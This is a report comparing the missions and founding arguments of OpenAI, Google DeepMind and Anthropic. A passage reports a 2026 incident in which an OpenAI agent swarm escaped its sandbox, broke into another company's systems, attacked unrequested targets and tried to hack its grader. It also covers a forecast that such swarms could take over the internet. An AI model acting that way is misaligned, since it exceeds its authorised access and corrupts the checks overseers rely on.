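# Mission cultures at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic compared

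## The three labs and what is meant by mission belief

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are three of the companies that build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. All three set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, or something close to it. All three told the people they hired that the work was for the good of humanity, and many of those people believed it. In this report, "mission culture" means whatever produces and sustains that belief inside a company, from the founders' arguments to hiring choices. The labs started with similar stated missions but ended up with very different owners, so comparing them gives some idea of what sustains or weakens such a belief.

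### The labs

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google DeepMind says the lab combined machine learning with neuroscience and tested its programs on games. One early program, DQN, learned to play 49 Atari games from the pixels on the screen, and AlphaGo later beat a world champion at Go. Google bought the company in 2014 and in 2023 merged it with Google Brain, an internal research group that had invented the Transformer, the network design behind almost all large language models. Brain had started in 2011 to explore how AI could transform Google's products, so the merger brought people who had joined Google into the same organisation as people who had joined a lab for general AI.

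Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several others founded OpenAI in San Francisco in December 2015 as a nonprofit. It added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and restructured in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and it controls a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The Foundation holds 26% of the shares, Microsoft roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors the remaining 47%. OpenAI restructured to raise money, explaining in *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* that investors providing capital at this scale wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness".

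Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. It is also a public benefit corporation, but unusually, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of its board. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026, after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

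Google DeepMind publishes its mission on its website, for instance on the page for *Finding humour in AI*. Anthropic's mission is the public benefit purpose in its certificate of incorporation. The company repeats this purpose on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale.

| Lab | Founders | Legal form today | Main source of money | Stated mission today |
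| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, Mustafa Suleyman | Part of Google, under the parent company Alphabet | Alphabet's own revenue | "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity" |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit foundation | Private investors, and sales of ChatGPT and access to models | "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" |
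| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and five others | Public benefit corporation listed on Nasdaq | Investors, and sales of its Claude models | "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" |

### What each lab has meant by AGI

DeepMind has the oldest claim to the term AGI. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper, Legg coined it in 2001 for a book by the researcher Ben Goertzel, unaware that someone else had already used it. The lab treats AGI as a matter of degree, so there need not be a particular day on which it arrives. Its 2023 "Levels of AGI" framework grades systems on how capable and how general they are, and the 2026 paper adds a scheme for measuring progress by separate cognitive abilities.

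OpenAI has used several conflicting definitions of AGI. Its Charter of April 2018 defined AGI by economic work, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". By 2024, OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* defined it by intelligence instead, as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A third definition came from a contract with Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer. Microsoft was to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived, so the two companies needed a more exact definition. The software developer Willison (2026) traced the history of this clause in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. Under a 2023 agreement, which the news site The Information reported the following year, AGI would count as achieved when OpenAI had systems able to earn its earliest investors their maximum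 total profit, about $100 billion. In October 2025 the companies gave an independent expert panel the job of verifying any declaration of AGI. In April 2026 they made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft independent of OpenAI's technical progress, and Willison concluded that the clause was dead.

Five months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Brockman, by then the company's president, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). When asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that AGI no longer triggered any contract terms and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The columnist Siegler, who quoted the exchange in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026), thought it would be more honest to call AGI a marketing term.

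At Anthropic, Dario Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI", which he pictures as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explains the phrase as machines with Nobel-level ability in many fields, such as chemistry and engineering. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei wrote in a January 2026 essay that such systems might exist within one or two years. Anthropic's legal purpose mentions only "advanced AI" and sets no threshold for what counts as advanced.

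Because AGI is loosely defined, two employees at different labs can both say that it is near and be predicting different things. A mission based on such a loose term is also hard to fail at, since nobody can say when the company should have achieved it. If Brockman is right, OpenAI's mission is no longer about the future, and its staff can start asking whether AGI benefits everyone.

### Mission belief and what it gets confused with

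Mission belief is a staff member's conviction that the lab's stated purpose is true, important and a reason to act, even when that requires personal sacrifice. The purpose is "true" here if the lab really is working toward it and humanity does better with this lab building the technology than without it. An employee who endorses the mission in a survey but would never act differently because of it does not have mission belief.

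A mission statement is separate from belief in the mission, and it can stay the same while much else changes. OpenAI kept its statement through the creation of a for-profit arm, a definition of AGI by profit and a recapitalisation. Altman (2026) repeats it in *Our principles*, but that document uses the term AGI only twice, where the much shorter Charter used it twelve times, and is mostly about giving as many people as possible access to AI. Anthropic did change its wording. Willison (2026) found that its 2021 certificate gave the aim as the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", which later versions replaced with humanity's long-term benefit. The new text probably did not change anyone's convictions when it was filed.

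Loyalty to a leader can look like mission belief. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, most of the staff signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft unless he was reinstated. Employees could have signed out of attachment to Altman, to protect the value of their shares, or because they thought the mission needed him, so their apparent readiness to sacrifice something doesn't establish mission belief. Only a case where supporting the leader conflicts with serving the mission can separate loyalty from mission belief.

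Of the things on this list, an investor needs only confidence that the company will win, while someone who believes in the mission can expect the company to lose. OpenAI committed in its Charter to consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others reach the goal. It also committed to stop competing with and start assisting a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. An OpenAI engineer who expected such a rival to build AGI first, and wanted to help it, would be taking the Charter literally.

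People can worry about AI risk without believing in a lab's mission, and this is most visible among the labs' critics. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, says in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) that many researchers he knows regard Anthropic as the "most likely company to get everyone killed". These researchers share the fear that led to Anthropic's founding but draw the opposite conclusion about the company.

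A harder case is the employee who thinks AGI is near and dangerous and doubts that her lab should be building it. She accepts that the purpose is important and may be willing to make sacrifices for it, but she rejects the claim that humanity is better off with this lab in the field. So she does not hold mission belief in her lab, however hard she works there. That seems right, because her worry gives her as much reason to slow the lab down as to help it.

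She could endorse OpenAI's mission and still oppose building AGI, because the mission sentence is about who benefits from AGI and the promise to build it comes only in the next sentence of the Charter. At Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the mission sentence itself includes the building. A literal reading would therefore class her as a believer at OpenAI but not at the other two labs, only because the missions are worded differently. To avoid this, the definition of mission belief has to include the claim about the lab's own role at all three labs.

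She might stay for the pay, or because she believes she is useful there. *AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism*, a 2024 essay in the Interconnects newsletter, makes roughly the second case, arguing that improving a system many people already use may do more good than founding another lab, though those who stay have to admit that they matter less than they did. Anthropic's founders were in a similar position at OpenAI. They still thought AGI mattered enormously but no longer trusted the company's leaders with it, so they left to start their own lab.

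Durability is how far mission belief still changes decisions after growth, commercial pressure and turnover. If everyone at a lab can recite the mission but nobody has ever delayed or declined anything because of it, the lab's mission belief is not durable.

### What counts as evidence

An act is evidence of belief to the extent that believers do it more often than other people would. To use invented numbers, suppose an outsider starts at even odds that a given employee holds mission belief. If 90% of believers and 80% of non-believers would tell a reporter that they care about the mission, hearing an employee say so multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.8, or about 1.13, and raises the probability from 50% to 53%. If 5% of believers and 0.5% of non-believers would turn down a large sum for the sake of the mission, seeing an employee do so multiplies the odds by ten and raises the probability from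 50% to 91%. Never having turned down such a sum is only weak evidence against belief. It lowers the probability to about 49%, because most believers never turn one down either, and many never face the choice.

Public statements are among the weaker evidence of mission belief because people who lack the belief have good reasons to make them. ResumeGeni's *How to Apply to Deepmind*, a guide for job-seekers, advises candidates to prepare a two-minute story connecting their "personal mission" to the lab's. Interconnects judged that the belief in AGI inside the leading labs "goes beyond marketing", while noting how easily it lets them tell compelling stories about themselves. Contracts can also limit what outsiders hear. For years OpenAI bound departing staff not to disparage it, a practice it began to reverse in 2024, so the silence of former staff under such a contract doesn't show that they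 were content.

Even a statement that seems to hurt the speaker needs careful interpretation. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies selling shares list everything that might go wrong to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning may reflect legal caution rather than candour. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the prospectus as downplaying both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He thought Anthropic wanted to claim a great mission while also sounding like a normal company.

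Personal sacrifices are better evidence, but they can be hard to interpret or observe. Giving up money is stronger evidence when the person needs it, so it means less from an employee who has already sold shares in a tender offer (an arranged sale that lets staff of a private company turn shares into cash) than from a new recruit. Refusing work is more relevant to durability because it changes what the lab does, but it usually happens in meetings that outsiders don't hear about.

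Leaving is the most visible act and the easiest to misread, since people also leave for better offers or because they are tired. Even a resignation on principle can be read in two ways. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, quit Anthropic in September 2026 over safety concerns. His exit is good evidence that the mission could still move someone at Anthropic to act, and equally good evidence that he no longer thought the company served it. It also left one fewer such person inside. On the day the company's shares began trading, Coxon joined more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters who were demanding a ban on using AI to build ever more powerful AI. He had already given up his job, so his protest added less to the evidence than his resignation had, and less than the same protest by a current employee would have.

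### Where the evidence comes from

Much of what outsiders know about how people inside the labs feel comes from anonymous interviews. Nolan's account of Anthropic is based on interviews with three former employees and two other people familiar with the company. Such people can describe things that official pages leave out, but those who have left and want to talk are not a fair sample of those who stayed. Their accounts of why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI also differ. Several told Nolan that the founders left because OpenAI's leaders neglected safety and seemed untrustworthy, while some added that personal conflict between Altman and Dario Amodei played a part.

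Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public emails that the founders wrote to one another with no thought of publication. These court exhibits are far better evidence of early belief than anything written for the public, but lawyers chose them to win a case, and they concern a handful of people at the top. Memoirs are weaker evidence because the writers know how the story turned out and have reputations to protect.

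Company documents are reliable on dates, share classes and official wording, but they are poor evidence of what anyone believes. They are also incomplete, especially for Anthropic, which has never been a nonprofit and so did not file the public documents that nonprofits must send to the US tax authority every year. Willison could read Anthropic's early certificates only because Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained copies from the state of Delaware and shared them online. The October 2026 prospectus filled many of the gaps, and a company that misleads investors in a prospectus risks being sued.

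Less is publicly known about DeepMind's internal affairs than about those of the other two labs. It has sold no shares to the public since Google bought it, so it has never had to publish a prospectus of its own, and no dispute between its founders has put their emails into court records. Google DeepMind's own short history runs from the founding in 2010 to the merger with Google Brain and leaves out the sale to Google. If fewer protests are known from DeepMind, there may have been fewer, or fewer may have leaked.

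A fair comparison has to apply the same test to each lab. When the stated purpose conflicted with the interests of the company or its staff, did anyone make a sacrifice to act on the purpose? Did that change what the lab did? Did such things still happen after the lab had grown? If a resignation over safety counts against OpenAI, it counts against Anthropic too, and an unchanged mission sentence earns Google DeepMind no more credit than OpenAI. Where there is no record, as is often the case for DeepMind, the answer is "unknown" rather than "no".

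## How the founders argued for building AGI

A recruit can learn what a lab is for from its mission statement, but not why that lab should be the one to do it, so the founders also had to argue for that. They made their arguments in interviews, emails and essays, and restating them as numbered premises makes it easier to see where each could fail.

### DeepMind: one careful project

Hassabis liked to give DeepMind's plan in two steps: "solve intelligence", and then use it to solve everything else. With the reasons filled in, the case runs roughly like this:

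1. Intelligence is a general ability, so a machine that has it can help with any problem, from disease to physics.
2. Researchers can build such a machine within a few decades by combining machine learning with neuroscience.
3. The machine could wipe out humanity if its builders are careless.
4. A single well-funded scientific project can afford to be careful, because nobody is close behind it.
5. Therefore DeepMind should build AGI patiently, as science, and then apply it to everything else.

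The idea that intelligence is one thing that people can "solve" owes a lot to Legg. In 2007 he and Marcus Hutter, his doctoral supervisor, defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned the definition into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent and $\mu$ is an environment, meaning any task with rewards that a computer could simulate. $V$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, and simpler environments get more weight. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. But the formula shows why it might make sense to solve intelligence before anything else, since a machine with a very high score would do well at nearly everything.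 The formula also leaves the choice of goal open, so a machine could score very highly and do terrible things.

In his 2008 thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg wrote that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power, and that careful preparation might avert disaster and bring great prosperity. In 2011, a year after co-founding DeepMind, he told Alexander Kruel in an interview for the online forum LessWrong that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century", ahead of engineered pathogens. Asked how likely humans were to go extinct within a year of human-level AI, he answered "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He also worried that by the time mainstream researchers noticed the danger, companies or governments might panic in secret and start an arms race.

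Given these risks, joining DeepMind would be hard to justify unless the lab could take its time, and Hassabis thought it could. He compared DeepMind to the Apollo programme, and in a 2022 episode of the lab's podcast he imagined that researchers close to AGI would pause their work on performance while the world's best scientists examined the systems in detail and perhaps proved things about them mathematically. He has also called for a "CERN for AGI", named after the European physics laboratory that many governments fund jointly.

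A lab can pause just before reaching AGI only if nobody else is about to get there. In 2010 that was a reasonable assumption, because almost no one with serious money was trying to build AGI. In 2015 OpenAI's founders started a rival lab, largely because they did not want Google and DeepMind to reach AGI alone. DeepMind's success probably made this more likely, since the closer one lab seems to AGI, the more reason outsiders have to fear it and compete. Even if Hassabis was sincere about caution, it might have made no difference, because people outside the lab could not verify it.

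After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, managers at Google declared a "code red", and within five months Google announced that it would merge DeepMind with Google Brain. Hassabis came close to conceding that the patient version of the plan was no longer possible when he told The Guardian in 2025 that, if he'd had his way, they would have left AI "in the lab for longer" and done more work like AlphaFold.

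The scientific half of the argument has done better. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, won Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. It shows that AI can be very useful to science, but not that general intelligence has to come first. DeepMind built it specifically for proteins, before anyone had solved intelligence, though it is often treated as proof of the two-step plan. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), an unreleased OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical problems that carry a million-dollar prize. This is closer to what DeepMind's founders had in mind, because OpenAI mostly builds general models rather than one system per problem.

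A researcher at Google DeepMind can therefore still believe that solving intelligence is the key to solving other problems, but she needs a new reason to think her lab should work on it at full speed. The obvious reason is that others will build AGI anyway, and less carefully. OpenAI's founders made this argument about DeepMind.

### OpenAI: someone other than Google

The founders made this argument to each other in emails that came out in Musk's lawsuit. On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". The technology would belong to the world through some sort of nonprofit, and the people who built it would get startup-like pay if it worked. A month later he wrote that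 the mission would be to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment".

1. People will build AGI whatever anyone does to prevent it.
2. Google is likely to build it first, and no single company should hold that much power.
3. A lab that does not have to make money for shareholders would use AGI for everyone's benefit.
4. That lab can protect everyone only if it is ahead of Google, or at least level with it.
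5. Therefore people who care about humanity should build AGI at OpenAI, and quickly enough to lead.

Musk was the most alarmed about Google. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its victory would be very bad news because of what he called its "one mind to rule the world" philosophy. Hassabis hoped that a single project would reach AGI first, so that nobody would have to rush. Musk was describing much the same outcome, but he feared that nobody would be able to stop Hassabis.

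The founders' argument goes wrong when the promise to work for everyone conflicts with the need to lead. They announced OpenAI in December 2015 with $1 billion in pledges and said it would not need to generate a financial return. By 2017 they realized that AGI would take far more computing power than donations could buy, and they began to negotiate over a for-profit company. That September, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that the structure he wanted could give him absolute control. In the same email they asked Altman whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. Musk had left the board by December 2018, when he told the others that they needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". OpenAI had been founded to keep one technology giant from controlling AGI, but after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, it depended on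 another.

On 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, Sutskever emailed his co-founders that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should share the benefits, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup". Sutskever also noted that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment. Early staff may therefore have joined for a principle that at least two of the founders regarded as temporary. This reflects worse on OpenAI than its critics' usual account, in which the founders believed in openness and competition forced them to give it up.

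Some of the secrecy came from people who were worried about safety, including Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI until the end of 2020. 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by The Information, says that in 2018 he began pressing colleagues to review papers for dangerous information before publishing them. His teams kept many of their code repositories and chat channels private, which caused friction in a company where people were used to seeing each other's work. A former executive, who compared the safety team to a priesthood, said that its fear that the unfinished GPT-3 might already be AGI delayed Microsoft's investment for months.

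The founders also did not settle who "everyone" was. In 2018, Amodei proposed that OpenAI require companies and governments that wanted access to its AGI to respect democracy and human rights. Other managers objected that OpenAI was in no position to judge who met that standard, and the proposal failed. They had a point, but if OpenAI could not decide which governments to trust with AGI, it is hard to see how it could ensure that AGI benefited everyone.

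OpenAI's first argument was about who should build AI, and it later developed a second about how to release it. In February 2019 it withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse, then published increasingly large versions over nine months while watching for harm. This was the beginning of iterative deployment, the policy of releasing systems in stages and correcting problems that emerge in use. Altman gave the fullest defence of it in a 2023 essay, *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He argued that a careful lab should release early and often, because people and institutions need time to adapt and they adapt to things they can use. He added that developers can't foresee every problem in the laboratory, and that mistakes with weak systems do less harm than mistakes with strong ones.

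Altman also argued that it was safer to start soon. If the world puts off AGI while computer chips pile up, the first AGI will have a great deal of spare hardware to run on and could improve very suddenly. This "compute overhang" argument would be more convincing if OpenAI had tried to limit the supply of chips, but in February 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was trying to raise trillions of dollars to expand it.

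Iterative deployment is a convenient belief for a company with products to sell, because it makes every launch part of the safety work, but that doesn't make it false. ChatGPT probably taught more people about AI than papers could have. But its release, which was meant to give society time to adapt, also set off Google's "code red" and so left everyone less time.

The policy also assumes that problems show up when people use a product, while they are still small. In July 2026 an OpenAI system escaped from its sandbox, the isolated environment in which the company was evaluating it, and broke into another company's computers. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes it as a swarm of AI agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their performance. No one was hurt and the damage was small, but this happened during a test rather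 than customers' use of a product, so releasing in stages would not have prevented it. Altman told Fortune that it was OpenAI's biggest single wake-up call. He now says that the company should neither train nor deploy a model unless it can make a credible case that people can monitor and control it. This is a substantial change to the 2023 argument, because caution now starts at training rather than at release. Fortune also reports that OpenAI has paused training runs to strengthen its safeguards, so the change has had some practical effect.

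### Anthropic: careful people at the front

When Amodei and his co-founders left OpenAI, they kept its belief that nobody could prevent AGI. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calls what humanity is entering a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable". They put much less weight on who would own the technology and much more on how its makers would behave. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives the reasoning that led to the company, which comes to this:

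1. Companies and governments will build powerful AI whether or not careful people take part.
2. The danger is serious but not fixed. It depends on how the builders train, test and release their systems.
3. A careful and successful company can make its rivals more careful too.
4. The risk it removes in this way is greater than the risk it adds by speeding up the field.
5. Therefore careful people should build powerful AI at Anthropic, and at or near the front.

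In a 2022 memo since made public in court records, Amodei put the chance of ruin at 20 to 30 percent, and 凤凰网 cites a similar estimate from him, a 25 percent chance that AI development ends very badly. He answers people who find it bizarre that he builds the technology anyway by arguing that the odds aren't fixed and that builders' choices can change them.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 25% without Anthropic. If the company speeds up the field enough to add three percentage points and its good example removes five, the total falls to 23% and Anthropic should exist. If it adds five and removes three, the total rises to 27% and it should not. People who accept the 25% can still disagree about whether Anthropic should exist, because the answer depends on the difference between two effects that nobody has measured. The reduction in risk also has to exceed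 the increase for each new model, not only for the founding of the company, because Anthropic could have made the world safer in 2021 and still make it more dangerous with its next release.

The third premise is what Amodei calls the race to the top. Other companies can adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes. Good practices attract talented people, so competitors have to match them, and published risk analyses help the public monitor the whole industry. Amodei insists that the term does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. An Anthropic spokesperson gave Nolan almost the same account in November 2026, speaking of making safety "something on which AI companies compete".

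Amodei's best example is a request he makes of recruits. In the November essay, he writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice. When one of them accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. He says that after a few candidates have done this, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He has been making this request for years. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned* (Fore, 2026) quotes him at a 2024 conference, where he said he asked people to write up their reasons in a document. After five of these, he said, the other company "gets really sick of it" and soon has a team doing the same thing.

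This is a clever use of competition, and it plausibly works for some things. A company that keeps losing good researchers because it has no interpretability team (people who study what goes on inside a model) can hire one. The approach is much less plausible for anything that would weaken a rival's position, such as delaying a model by six months. The evidence is also one-sided. Amodei doesn't name the companies or the practices, and rivals may have had other reasons for what they did. Public documents are better evidence, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published safety frameworks within eight months of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The request probably also affects the recruits. After explaining in writing to a company she turned down that she chose Anthropic on principle, a recruit will find it harder to think of the work as just a well-paid job.

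Critics object that this argument can justify any amount of speed, since Anthropic would have to catch up to gain influence and then stay ahead to keep it. The company's record gives them some support, because its leaders used the same basic case for holding back in 2022 and for leading in 2026. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, Anthropic explained that it had trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company also generally did not publish its capabilities work, to avoid speeding up progress. By September 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described Anthropic as winning the race, preparing to sell shares and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion.

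The investor Bill Gurley, who has no money in Anthropic, makes the charge more rudely. 凤凰网 quotes a text message in which he writes that once people claim a "noble" mission, they can rationalise all kinds of behaviour. He was complaining about Anthropic's lobbying for regulation, which he thinks is meant to hold back smaller competitors, but his point applies at least as well to building bigger models. Brad Carson, who runs a political nonprofit that Anthropic funds, replies that Amodei is highly principled and neither a cynic nor an opportunist. Carson may well be right, but sincere people can also rationalise, often more effectively than insincere ones.

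Amodei grants part of the objection, writing in the November essay that there is "a real tension here", because the race to the top works better for the company in the lead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". A footnote adds that it still works to some extent from behind. This weakens his case for leading more than he seems to notice. If Anthropic could influence its rivals for the better from second or third place, being first would only add to that influence, and he would have to show that the added influence outweighs the added acceleration.

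Amodei's main defence is that Anthropic has at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the mission. Holding back Claude in 2022 is probably the best-known case. ChatGPT came out that November and made OpenAI a household name, so the sacrifice may have been enormous. The decision put the mission ahead of the company's interest, which is the test that matters here. It also shows how little one lab's restraint achieves when another is ready to launch, and both Amodei and his critics can use that point in their arguments.

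Amodei has also changed his mind about speed. In the September essay he argues that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models, because AI is increasingly building the next generation of AI and because of the escape at OpenAI. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If so, every month by which competition from Anthropic has brought those models closer added to the risk. But Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to learn from, and compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, only acceleration from now on adds much risk. This position is reasonable, but it also excuses everything Anthropic did while it was catching up.

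Amodei's proposed remedy would require Anthropic to give up less than one might expect. The company has committed on its own to giving outside evaluators access like that of employees, which is a real concession. But slowing development depends on agreement with other companies and governments, and Amodei says it would let developers do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Musk and Altman both responded favourably. Karpf accepts that commercial racing is dangerous and is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but he asks why the man who is winning should have so much say over how fast every company develops AI.

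Amodei rejects stopping AI development for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't just stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it, since it is unclear what a lead would consist of or how a slightly better model would produce military domination. Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances.

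The founders' other arguments all depend on the belief that careful building can succeed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this and hardly argues for it. A month earlier, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the disagreement more generously, writing that the company is great if the problems are difficult but within reach of its methods, and that the outlook is bad for everyone if they are much harder than that. The main disagreement seems to be about whether operational care is enough. If it is, the world needs a race to be more careful, but if it isn't, the race to the top gives every lab a better safety department and leaves the outcome much the same.

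### What could prove them wrong

OpenAI's success has already refuted the argument of DeepMind's founders, who needed a period in which nobody else was close. OpenAI's founders argued in 2015 for anyone but Google, and a rival could refute that argument too if it were trustworthy as well as successful. If Anthropic is now winning, as Karpf says, an OpenAI employee who accepts the 2015 argument has to decide whether Anthropic would do as well by humanity. If it would, she no longer has that reason to race, and OpenAI promised in its Charter to help in such a situation. Anthropic's argument is hard to refute this way, because each outcome fits it. If a careless rival succeeds, Amodei was right that powerful AI was coming anyway, and if a careful one does, the race to the top worked. Anthropic's own success would give it more influence, as the argument intends.

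The launch of ChatGPT made it harder for DeepMind to keep the technology in the laboratory, as it had hoped to. For OpenAI, the launch was a triumph of iterative deployment, but it also started a race that made careful deployment harder. Anthropic would have been embarrassed in early 2023 to launch a product that pushed capabilities forward, but by 2026 such launches are a normal part of its role as a leading company.

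Legg was the most willing of the founders to give dates. In his 2011 interview he put the chance of human-level AI at 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. If it hasn't arrived by 2050, he will have been badly wrong, but DeepMind's founding argument would be only slightly weaker, because it didn't depend on AGI arriving soon. A long delay would weaken the arguments for OpenAI and Anthropic more, because their founders said they could not wait when somebody else was about to build AGI. Altman has made it hard to establish that AGI is late, telling Fortune that people can get "too hung up" on whether a system exactly meets the definition of AGI.

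Amodei has made forecasts that can be tested. He wrote in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one at OpenAI might be able to take over the entire internet, and that AI could cure most major diseases in 5 to 10 years. Both forecasts are about what "could" happen, which makes them harder to prove wrong, but his case for urgency will look weaker if swarms are still harmless in late 2027. That would not weaken his case for Anthropic, because careful people would still have reason to be at the front of a slower field.

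To refute that case, someone would have to show that competitors don't copy Anthropic's practices, or that its lead speeds up the field enough to outweigh the benefit of those practices. Nobody outside the labs can measure this well, and it isn't clear that anybody inside can. Amodei says that if Anthropic ever came to believe that it was impossible to build AI safely, "we would stop", but the November essay doesn't specify what evidence would convince him. The Responsible Scaling Policy sets rules for continuing with care by tying particular safeguards to particular capabilities, but it doesn't test whether the company is doing more good than harm.

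All this makes Anthropic's argument the easiest of the three to keep believing as circumstances change. An employee could accept it when the company was small and behind, and can still accept it now that the company is large and ahead. But it gives her little guidance. If she is asked to work on a faster model, she can't tell from the argument for founding the company whether this is the model that adds more risk than it removes.

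## Chants, all-hands talks and other shared practices

Most employees hear a founder's argument repeatedly and in pieces, at meetings and parties, and few work through it premise by premise. The repetition helps them remember it. In a full room, unlike when reading an essay, each person can also see that everyone else is hearing it.

### How a private belief becomes a shared one

In his 2001 book *Rational Ritual*, the political scientist Michael Chwe argued that one purpose of weddings, inaugurations and rallies is to create common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. People need common knowledge, he argued, when each of them wants to act only if the others will.

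Suppose a hypothetical lab has 100 engineers, and 60 of them would refuse to work on a launch they thought reckless, but only if each expected at least 30 colleagues to refuse too. If each of the 60 thinks she is almost alone, nobody refuses, and an anonymous survey that only managers see doesn't change that. If all 60 raise their hands against the launch at a meeting, each learns that enough colleagues share her objection and that the others know this too. They might then refuse, even though nobody has changed her mind about the launch.

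The same meeting can also mislead people. If 50 of the 60 raised their hands only to fit in, everyone overestimates how many would refuse, and the ten sincere engineers are left to refuse alone when the time comes. So it helps to know who means it, and many anthropologists think people show this by making sacrifices. Joseph Henrich calls such acts credibility-enhancing displays. According to *Religion and Morality*, a review of the psychological research, leaders win trust and devotion by making sacrifices themselves, not just by recommending them to others.

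Sosis and Bressler (2003) ran the best-known test of this idea in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, using historical data on 83 communes in the nineteenth-century United States. They counted the demands each commune made of its members, both rituals to perform and things to give up, such as alcohol, meat or contact with outsiders, and compared the count with how long the commune lasted. Religious communes that demanded more survived longer, but among secular communes the number of demands made no clear difference.

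Sosis explains the gap with the anthropologist Roy Rappaport's idea that a ritual binds people most strongly when it rests on claims nobody can test. Members of a secular commune can ask whether giving up coffee does any good, and may decide that it doesn't. *Estimated costs and benefits of participation in an extreme ritual in Mauritius*, a 2025 study, fits this explanation, since committed members saw greater benefits, especially supernatural ones, in a painful ritual.

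The evidence has weaknesses. Communes that last have more time to add rules, so longevity may lead to costly demands as well as result from them. *Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (Bader, Mencken and Parker, 2006) studied 454 modern American communes and found that religion had no significant direct effect on survival after controlling for other factors. The number of residents, land ownership and the commune's existing age did matter. The study tested religion rather than costly demands, so it doesn't refute Sosis and Bressler, but it suggests that a group can last for material reasons.

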